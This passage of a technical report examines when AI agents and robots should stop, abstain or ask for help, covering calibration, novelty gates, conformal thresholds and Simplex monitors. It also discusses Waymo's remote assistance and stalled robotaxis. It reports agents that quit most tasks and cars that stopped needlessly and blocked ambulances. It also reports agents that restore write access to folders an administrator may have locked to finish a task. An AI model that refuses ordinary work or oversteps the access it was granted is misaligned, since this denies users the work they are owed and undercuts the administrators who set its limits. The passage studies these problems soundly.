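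Plaut and colleagues also tested whether correct answers got higher probabilities than wrong ones. A model that always gives 0.9 to its correct answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models, AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs.

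Both results matter when choosing when to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining to answer earns nothing. If p is the true chance of being correct, the expected score for answering is:

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above c/(1 + c), so when c is 2 the model should answer only if p is above two thirds. A model that assigns 95% to an answer when its real chance of being right is 60% would answer anyway, and lose 0.2 points per question on average. Plaut and colleagues therefore chose each model's threshold using 20 questions with known answers, rather than assuming the probabilities were accurate. With c equal to 2, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B improved from −112.9 to −2.7, but it could have scored zero by declining every question.

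Chat training seems to spoil the calibration. Plaut says that base models, which have had only pretraining, are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports similar results for them on open-ended questions. Post-training distorts the information about uncertainty but does not erase it.

Confidence is harder to interpret in an agent's task than in a multiple-choice question. When several actions would be fine, low confidence no longer suggests a mistake, as with photographs that have several valid labels. An agent also produces many tokens over many steps, and it is unclear how to combine their probabilities into one score. Some developers do not make the probabilities available, which is why Plaut and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

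### Telling agents that they may quit

A developer can also tell the agent to stop when it sees a risk, without computing a score. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), using 12 language models and 144 tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the results of using tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The user's instructions are well-meant but leave out something important, and the simulator is set up to make the agent's assumptions go wrong.

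Each model attempted the tasks under three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt added that the agent could stop whenever it wanted. Under the "specified quit" prompt, the agent had to stop if it could not rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely, but it was not supposed to quit if another action was definitely safe or if it could safely find out more first. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote this last prompt, which reduces the risk that it was tailored to the test.

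In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the baseline prompt, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With the simple prompt, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it stopped because the transfer was irreversible and asked which address to use.

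A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The simple prompt raised the average safety score by 0.17 and had almost no effect on helpfulness. The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models, as these results for the baseline and specified prompts show:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
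|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The six open models gained only about 0.15 in safety, and their helpfulness rose slightly. So the average loss in helpfulness is near zero partly because the average includes models that hardly ever quit.

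Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon almost three quarters of its tasks and remain about as helpful because its helpfulness score under the baseline prompt was already low, at about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Every task contained a gap or a hidden risk, so the experiment does not measure the equivalent of a gate's false alarm rate, which is how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary, clear request.

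The safety score also favours quitting by design. It penalizes risky uses of tools, so an agent that stops before doing anything risky gets the full 3 points. If every task that Claude 4 Sonnet quit earned 3 points, those tasks would account for 2.17 of its average of 2.22. A capable agent can also avoid harm in other ways. GPT-5 came close to the same safety score while quitting far less, and it was nearly twice as helpful.

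The specified prompt both offers the option to quit and stresses safety. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that Bonagiri and colleagues did not test a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so some of the 0.40 improvement might come from greater general caution. The small effect of the simple prompt suggests that permission to quit is not enough by itself, but it does not show how much the option adds to a strong safety warning. Plaut plans to test a safety-only prompt for comparison.

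Under the specified prompt, the agent decides whether to quit based on consequences and missing information rather than familiarity, so the prompt is not really a novelty gate. For example, a routine Bitcoin transfer can still have two possible addresses. Targeting harm directly is an advantage in principle, but the agent has to recognize the risk itself, and the models that rarely quit benefited little from being told to.

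### When deployed agents stop to ask

There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask its user a question. In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

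The reasons for stopping have little to do with unfamiliarity as such. In a separate sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

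Most of these are requests for something only the user can supply, such as a preference or a password. A novelty score could not have identified them reliably, because choices between two reasonable designs are common in ordinary programming.

Anthropic interprets the increase with complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that a product feature called Plan Mode may affect the results. The data do not include how often Claude should have stopped but did not. The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so at least some of those interruptions probably came after Claude had acted on a mistaken assumption.

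In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents from many companies using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and people could not check the underlying conversations. Still, the figure suggests that a gate that stopped an agent only before irreversible actions would interrupt far less of its work than one that stopped it at every surprise.

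### What blocking would give up

A capable agent can often recover from a surprise without help. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how often this happens for agents that work through the command line. They took tasks the agents could normally do and changed something in the environment without telling the agents. For example, a folder the agent expected to write to might be read-only. The goal and the test for success stayed the same.

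They built these tasks with an automated process called AGNI:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times.
2. The system examines a successful attempt for an assumption that the instructions did not mention.
3. It changes the environment so that the assumption is false.
4. It keeps the new task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once without being told what changed.

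Seven models then made five attempts at each of 345 pairs of original and changed tasks, drawn from three benchmarks. The table gives their success rates, in percent:

| Benchmark | Average, original | Average, changed | GPT-5.5, original | GPT-5.5, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1 | 53.4 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| TB-Lite | 63.6 | 37.6 | 93.2 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2 | 39.8 | 88.8 | 79.7 |

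The changes hurt every model's performance, which supports having some kind of check. But a gate that stopped the agent whenever its environment differed from what it expected would have reduced success on the changed tasks to zero unless someone stepped in. GPT-5.5 would have lost the 72% to 80% of attempts in which it succeeded. These figures probably overstate how many successes blocking would prevent in general, because the selection process removed every change that GPT-5.5 could not handle.

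Strong and weak models differed more in how they responded to novelty than in whether they detected it. On the changed Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected something unusual in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%, and weaker models more often repeated what had already failed. An alarm that only signaled novelty would usually have been redundant for Grok-4.20.

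Specific information helped much more. When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered about 72% of the lost performance on average. This suggests that a monitor able to identify what has changed could help more by telling the agent about it than by stopping the agent.

Practice on changed environments also helped. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on equal numbers of tasks with and without changes. It then succeeded on 29.5% of new changed tasks, compared with 11.1% after the same amount of training on ordinary tasks only, and it did slightly better on unchanged tasks as well. Because it still failed most of the changed tasks, a developer might reasonably gate it more strictly than GPT-5.5.

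However, the study measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they did so safely. Singh and colleagues note that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by breaking operating rules. For example, they count it as successful adaptation if an agent restores write access to a read-only folder and finishes the job. That is useful if the setting was a mistake, but if an administrator locked the folder to protect its contents, a gate should have blocked the command.

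## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Someone has to choose the novelty score above which the agent must stop. If this threshold is low, the coffee robot calls its owner about a new tablecloth, but if it is high, the robot reaches past the vase without asking. Choosing it requires judging how many needless calls are worth accepting to prevent one broken vase, which can't be determined by measuring familiar counters.

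### When deferring is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's intended action has a probability p of doing harm. The harm would cost H. Deferring would cost c, which includes the helper's time and any damage from the delay (a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash). If deferring reliably prevents the harm, acting costs pH on average and deferring costs c. The agent should therefore defer when

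pH > c, or equivalently p > c/H

If calling the owner takes one minute of their time and a broken vase is as bad as losing 200 minutes, the robot should call whenever the chance of breaking the vase is above 0.5%. It should therefore call even when it is 99% sure the vase is safe.

This is a version of Chow's rule, named after C.-K. Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to 1957. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the costs of a correct answer (C_c), a rejection (C_r) and an error (C_e). The model should defer when its chance of error is above (C_r − C_c)/(C_e − C_c). The earlier rule for chat models that lose c points for a wrong answer is the special case where C_c = −1, C_r = 0 and C_e = c.

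In the most common form, an error has a penalty of 1, deferring has a penalty of c, and the classifier defers if its top probability is 1 − c or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact probability. When c is 0.2, the classifier only has to determine whether the top probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The penalty for deferring can vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, calling a person at three in the morning has a higher penalty than calling at noon, so the robot should accept more risk before making the call.

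But a novelty score is not a probability of harm. If harm becomes more likely as the score rises, some threshold on the score matches c/H, but finding it requires examples of harm at different scores. If a new tablecloth scores higher than a vase, no single threshold will stop the robot for the vase but not the tablecloth. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that even for ordinary classifiers, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

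Chow's rule also relies on the classifier's own probabilities, which can be high for wrong answers when inputs are far from the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot distinguish the right answer from the others, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training examples. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for handling both. It combines the classifier's top probability with a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the input is under the familiar distribution than under the OOD one. The rule's constants depend on the penalty for missing an OOD input, the limit on how often the classifier may abstain, and the share of inputs that are familiar when the classifier is in use.

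A developer worried about unforeseen situations knows neither the OOD distribution nor how often such situations will occur. *SCOD* (2024) starts with a quantity that is easier to specify, the smallest share of familiar inputs the gate must accept. It then minimizes a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs and the share of OOD inputs the gate accepts. Engineers can check whether a gate meets the required minimum using familiar data alone, which helps explain why they so often start from a tolerable false alarm rate instead of a numerical penalty for harm.

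### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

A tolerable false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose an agent passes through 10,000 states, and its action would be harmful in 10 of them. A gate with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 8 of the 10. It also blocks 1% of the other 9,990 states, or about 100. Only 8 of its roughly 108 alarms, or about 7%, are real.

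In general, if b is the share of states that are harmful, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Recall of 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 100 harmful states instead of 10 | 80 | 99 | 45% |

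Perfect recall barely helps, but cutting the false alarm rate tenfold helps a lot. The last row uses the same gate as the first, in a setting where harm is more common. The gate's AUROC would be the same in both rows, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate of harm.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on the costs again. The gate prevents 8 harms at the price of 108 calls, so it pays for itself if one harm is worse than about 13.5 calls. That is easily true of a broken vase and probably false of spilt sugar. (This assumes that the owner looks as carefully at the hundredth call as at the first.)

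An average like this can still lead to the wrong threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall to 90% and the false alarm rate to 5%, so that the gate catches 9 harms with about 509 calls. If each harm is as bad as 100 calls, preventing all 9 is worth 900 calls, for a net benefit of 391. The stricter gate has a higher net benefit, 692 calls, because catching the ninth harm takes about 400 extra calls. The best threshold is the one at which the next alarm would prevent just enough harm, on average, to justify the call.

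### False alarms over a long task

An agent faces the gate at every step, so small error rates add up. If the false alarm rate is f per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of T steps is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of being interrupted. To hold that chance to 5%, the rate must fall to about 0.05%, or one step in 2,000. A task of 1,000 steps would need a rate of about 0.005%. Thresholds this strict usually lower recall, because some harmful states score no higher than the most unusual familiar ones.

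Real steps are rarely independent. If the lighting looks odd to the coffee robot now, it will probably look odd a second later. Suppose the 100 steps fall into ten independent blocks of ten, and the steps in a block always trigger the alarm together. The chance of an interruption is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If all 100 steps always trigger the alarm together, it is 1%. As long as the agent carries on after each alarm, the average number of alarms per task is one in every case. Correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks, so most tasks run without interruption and a few have many alarms.

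The limit of 0.05% per step is safe however correlated the steps are, because the chance of at least one alarm in 100 steps can't exceed the sum of the 100 separate chances. When steps are strongly correlated, the limit is much stricter than necessary.

Repeated checks can also improve recall. A gate with a 20% chance of catching a danger at each step has an 89% chance of catching it within ten independent steps. But a gate tends to miss the same danger repeatedly when the steps are similar, and it may have only one chance to catch an irreversible action.

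### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate on familiar inputs at or below a chosen limit, α, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the procedure for detecting outliers:

1. Set aside n familiar examples that played no part in training the detector.
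2. Compute their novelty scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score is above it.

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new familiar example is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the others, and it triggers a false alarm only if it lands in the top ten, a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This assumes the examples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their probabilities.

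The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the false alarm rate from any particular set can be higher or lower. For example, with 1,000 calibration examples and a limit of 10%, the true rate will typically be between 8% and 12%.

Successive steps of one task are not exchangeable with steps from other tasks, so robotics researchers usually calibrate on whole runs. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) smooth each run's scores over 50 steps, keep only the highest value, and choose the threshold from these maxima. If the highest score in a run stays below the threshold, so does every other score. The method therefore bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run, however correlated the steps within a run are, provided that the runs themselves are exchangeable.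 *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives this bound for scores that accumulate over time.

Calibrating on runs with a false alarm limit of 5% per run takes as few as 19 successful runs. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score in any of them, and there is about a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is more than double the limit. A looser limit is common. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets each task's threshold at the 90th percentile of the runs' highest scores, which accepts false alarms in about one successful run in ten.

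### What the bound does not cover

The guarantee applies only to new inputs that come from the same source as the calibration data. A counter in a new colour comes from a different source, even if the robot could handle it well. The language-model monitor from Feng and colleagues kept false alarms within a 1% limit on familiar safe conversations but flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili ones. This did not violate the guarantee, because the calibration did not cover Swahili. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and new operators can invalidate the guarantee in the same way.

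Sometimes a threshold carries over to new tasks anyway. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unseen tasks, so thresholds from the familiar tasks seemed to work on the unseen ones. This result covers one detector and one set of tasks, and engineers can find out whether a threshold carries over only after trying the new tasks.

Engineers can partly correct for covariate shift by changing how much each calibration score counts toward the threshold. If dark kitchens made up 5% of the calibration data but make up half of the kitchens in use, scores from dark kitchens should get more weight. *A Gentle Introduction* describes this method, which weights each example by how much more likely it is under the new conditions than in the calibration data. The method can't correct for vases if no calibration run contained one, because there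 are no scores to reweight.

The bound also gives no information about recall. A detector that ignores its input and outputs a random number would satisfy it. With a limit of 1%, it would flag 1% of familiar states and 1% of harmful ones. A related method, conformal risk control, can bound the share of harmful cases that a gate misses, but it needs labelled examples from the same source as the future cases, and nobody has these for an unforeseen harm.

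Hitting the target rate can be a sign that the gate isn't responding to unfamiliar states. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) set thresholds using the agent's confidence on ordinary CoinRun levels, then applied them to levels where the coin had moved. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, made the agent ask for help in about 20% of steps. The request rate matched the target because moving the coin had hardly changed how often the agent's confidence was low. A gate that responded to the change should have triggered more requests than planned.

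The way engineers calibrate affects recall as well as false alarms. FIPER, the robot failure detector that combines the novelty of observations with uncertainty about actions, comes with a proved bound on false alarms in successful familiar runs. Its developers state in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that they cannot prove a similar bound on missed failures without failure data. They also compared thresholds computed separately for each step, which the proof does not cover, with one constant threshold computed from whole runs:

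| Alarm when | Threshold from | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Each step | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Whole runs | 59% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Each step | 100% | 95% |
| Either score is high | Whole runs | 93% | 57% |

These are averages over limits between 1% and 10%. Even the most cautious combination flagged more successes than those limits allow, probably in part because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions. The researchers had also used the same runs for training and calibration, although the proof strictly requires separate runs. The gate in the third row checked many steps with a threshold meant for one, so it caught every failure but also stopped almost every success.

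Another approach limits the share of alarms that are false, which was 93% in the example with 10,000 states. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) converts each score into a p-value, roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high. A standard procedure can then sort the p-values in a batch and flag the smallest, keeping the expected share of alarms that are false below a limit. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the actual share in the batch rather than the expected share.

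This procedure takes a lot of calibration data when novelty is rare. To flag 10 states out of 10,000 with a limit of 10%, it needs p-values of 0.0001 or less, which require at least 9,999 calibration examples. An agent also has to act before the rest of the batch arrives. A "true" alarm here means any input from a different source, so flagging a harmless new tablecloth counts as a success.

### ThriftyDAgger and intervention budgets

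Engineers can also start from how much help is available. *ThriftyDAgger*, by Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), is a method for robots that learn by imitating a person and can hand over control when they need a demonstration. The supervisor names a budget, α, which is the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. Two gates then operate at every step:

- **Novelty:** the score is the disagreement within an ensemble of policies, measured as the variance of their proposed actions.
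- **Risk:** a network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from here, with later success counting for less. The risk score is one minus that estimate.

Each threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of its score over the states the robot has already visited. With a budget α of 1%, the robot asks for help if either score is above its 99th percentile. The risk gate is for familiar states that demand precision, such as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth.

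Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training with a 1% budget, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Letting a person watching the robot decide when to step in lowered this to 57. Removing either gate lowered it to 49, which is good evidence that novelty and risk supply different information. With help available, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, although that is still compatible with a failure rate of more than 10%.

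The robot switched to human control at 1.15% of steps for novelty and 0.79% for risk. Each figure is close to the budget, but together they come to nearly twice 1%, because each gate has its own quantile. The budget also counts interruptions and not how long they last. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

burden = C · (L + I)

where C is the number of interruptions, L the time lost in switching and I the number of actions the person takes per interruption. In successful training runs, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interruptions and 43.6 human actions, against 1.46 and 13.2 for LazyDAgger, an earlier method. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden only if each switch cost more than about 52 steps of the person's time.

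Switching does seem to disrupt people who have other work to do. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33.0 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the figures were 5.1 and 20.9.

A budget still implicitly weighs harms against interruptions. If a 1% budget happens to put the threshold where the chance of harm is 2%, the supervisor is in effect treating one harm as equal to 50 interruptions. Nobody chose that ratio, and it changes as the robot learns. The gates can also interrupt at the wrong times, because their effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both estimates, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

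Later methods try to improve the timing of the agent's requests for help. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a network to predict when an expert would step in, using states where the agent's action differs from the expert's. The agent asks for help when this prediction is above the 95th percentile for its own past states, and the system updates the threshold after each demonstration. In a driving simulator, after 2,000 steps of expert help, an agent trained this way succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert had control for a similar share of training (24% and 21%), so the timing of the requests probably explains much of the difference. However, the experts were neural networks, and a tired or distracted person might teach less well.

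*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses task progress instead of novelty to decide when a robot should request help. A general-purpose model estimates from the robot's video how much of the task is complete. The robot requests help if this estimate falls sharply within 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225. Settings transferred reliably to other tasks when tuned on several tasks, but not when tuned on only one. The researchers used a single configuration for eight tasks.

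On four real tasks, the average success rate without help rose from 49% to 64% after two rounds of training, compared with 53% for ThriftyDAgger. With 20 test runs per task, some of that gap could be chance. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık observed that ThriftyDAgger often called for help during runs that were going well. Their own gate can call too late or not at all, because it reacts only once the task has visibly gone wrong. A coffee robot that knocked over a vase might not trigger the gate, since the robot would still be making progress on the coffee.

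Asking for help is also worthwhile only if the mentor can do better than the agent. If the mentor would cause the same harm with probability q, the agent should defer when (p − q)H > c. *When and What to Teach* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate websites. Its gate uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could fix the current failure, and does not ask for help if the teacher probably could not.

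## Stopping, falling back or asking for help

When an alarm blocks the agent's planned action, something else has to happen, and even doing nothing has consequences. If the coffee robot freezes while tilting a full kettle over a mug, the water keeps pouring.

Engineers have five main options, and each works only under certain conditions:

| Response | Time | Reversibility | Who must be available |
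|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Waiting must not make things worse | The agent must be able to pick up where it stopped | Nobody at first, but someone may have to restart it |
| Switch to a simple verified controller | The switch must come while that controller can still keep things safe | Nothing irreversible may have begun | Nobody, if engineers built and checked the controller beforehand |
| Take a cautious version of the action | The agent must have time to notice trouble and stop | A small step must do little harm, or harm that someone can undo | Nobody |
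| Ask one question | The answer must arrive before the situation changes | The agent must be able to wait safely | Someone who can judge the situation from what the agent sends |
| Hand over control | A person must have time to understand the situation and act | The person must still be able to correct what the agent has begun | A skilled person, for as long as the problem lasts |

A programming agent can often wait an hour for an answer because its files will stay the same, while a car in traffic can't wait that long. Even a programming agent may leave a database unusable if it stops halfway through changing it.

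Whether damage can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns to avoid states the agent can't get out of alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. If the agent ends up in one anyway, it asks for help. Asking afterward is fine if the object is a spoon, which a person can put back on the table, but the robot has to ask before it moves if the object is a vase that could break.

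### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they trust. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- A high-performance controller, in their case a neural network, normally runs the system.
- A safe controller performs simple operations, such as bringing the system to a halt.
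- A safety monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the safe controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose the coffee robot rolls towards a table at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 0.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor should start braking once the table is less than 0.6 metres away. If it waits until the table is 0.4 metres away, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

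The design in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) checks each proposed action and switches to a safe controller if the action would lead, within one time step, to a state the safe controller might not be able to handle.

Unlike a novelty gate, this monitor reacts to a familiar table that is too close and ignores unfamiliar wallpaper. But engineers have to define in advance what counts as unsafe, and they need to know how the machine moves. A controller that provably avoids tables may still knock a vase off the counter if nobody defined that as unsafe. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write equations covering every unsafe situation for complex systems. For a small rover, they instead used a safety envelope, a set of limits on variables such as speed and distance from obstacles. They mention OOD detection as a possible extra trigger but did not test it.

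A novelty alarm could cover some dangers that the engineers left out of their definition, but only if it came while the agent could still recover. In the simulated spacecraft test, the detector with the best AUROC for enlarged movements took 297 steps to raise an alarm. If the spacecraft had become unrecoverable after 200 steps, even a perfect backup controller triggered by that alarm would have started too late to save it.

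The backup controller can also be hard to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

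The monitor also needs a rule for when to switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back once the system is safe and stable. If the same distance triggered both switches, the coffee robot could flip back and forth at 0.6 metres. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The robot could brake at 0.6 metres but resume normal control only when the table is at least 1 metre away.

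### Slowing down, asking and handing over

The agent can keep working by taking a more cautious version of the action. For example, the coffee robot could move its arm at a tenth of the usual speed and stop at the first contact. This helps only if the gentler action does less harm, and a gentle push that knocks a vase off the edge of the counter does as much harm as a hard one.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a problem of this kind in 2026, in which they detected a hazard but responded too weakly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars on faster roads that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

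Answering a single question takes a person little time. In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its cars ask for advice when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if they could proceed confidently. The average answer takes seconds. The car stays in control, usually resolves the question before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One helper can serve about 43 cars only because the helpers do not watch them continuously.

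A helper's answer can be wrong, though. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a helper in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hit, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause.

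A report from Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* investigation argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for this kind of question. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it would not have needed to ask about the bus if it could reliably tell that "no" was the wrong answer.

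An agent that hands over control doesn't have to reduce the problem to one question, but the helper needs a faster connection and more skill. Waymo, which says it has never used remote driving, reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US helpers and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, a remote driver's command would take effect at least half a second after the event that prompted it, not counting the driver's reaction time. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres in half a second. Tesla told the senator's office that its operators can drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 miles per hour.

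### When San Francisco's traffic lights went dark

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped abruptly at dark traffic lights. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars handled a large power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo eventually suspended its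 service and told the cars to pull over and park.

The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo said just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

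According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve stalled Waymo cars manually in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the outage. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had told state regulators in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That may be accurate, but delaying one ambulance can do more harm than many needless stops.

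Each request may have been reasonable by itself. The trouble was that hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask. Suppose 800 cars share 20 free helpers and each answer takes 30 seconds. The helpers can give 40 answers a minute, or one per car every 20 minutes. If each car normally drives for an hour between questions, hardly any of them have to wait. If a blackout makes every car ask after five minutes of driving, each still gets only one answer every 20 minutes, so it spends about 15 of those minutes waiting. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones.)

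This complicates the rule that an agent should defer when the chance of harm, p, is above c/H, because the loss from deferring, c, depends on how many other agents are deferring. A longer queue raises c, so the chance of harm must be higher to justify joining it. A fleet with a fixed threshold therefore asks for help too often when helpers are busiest.

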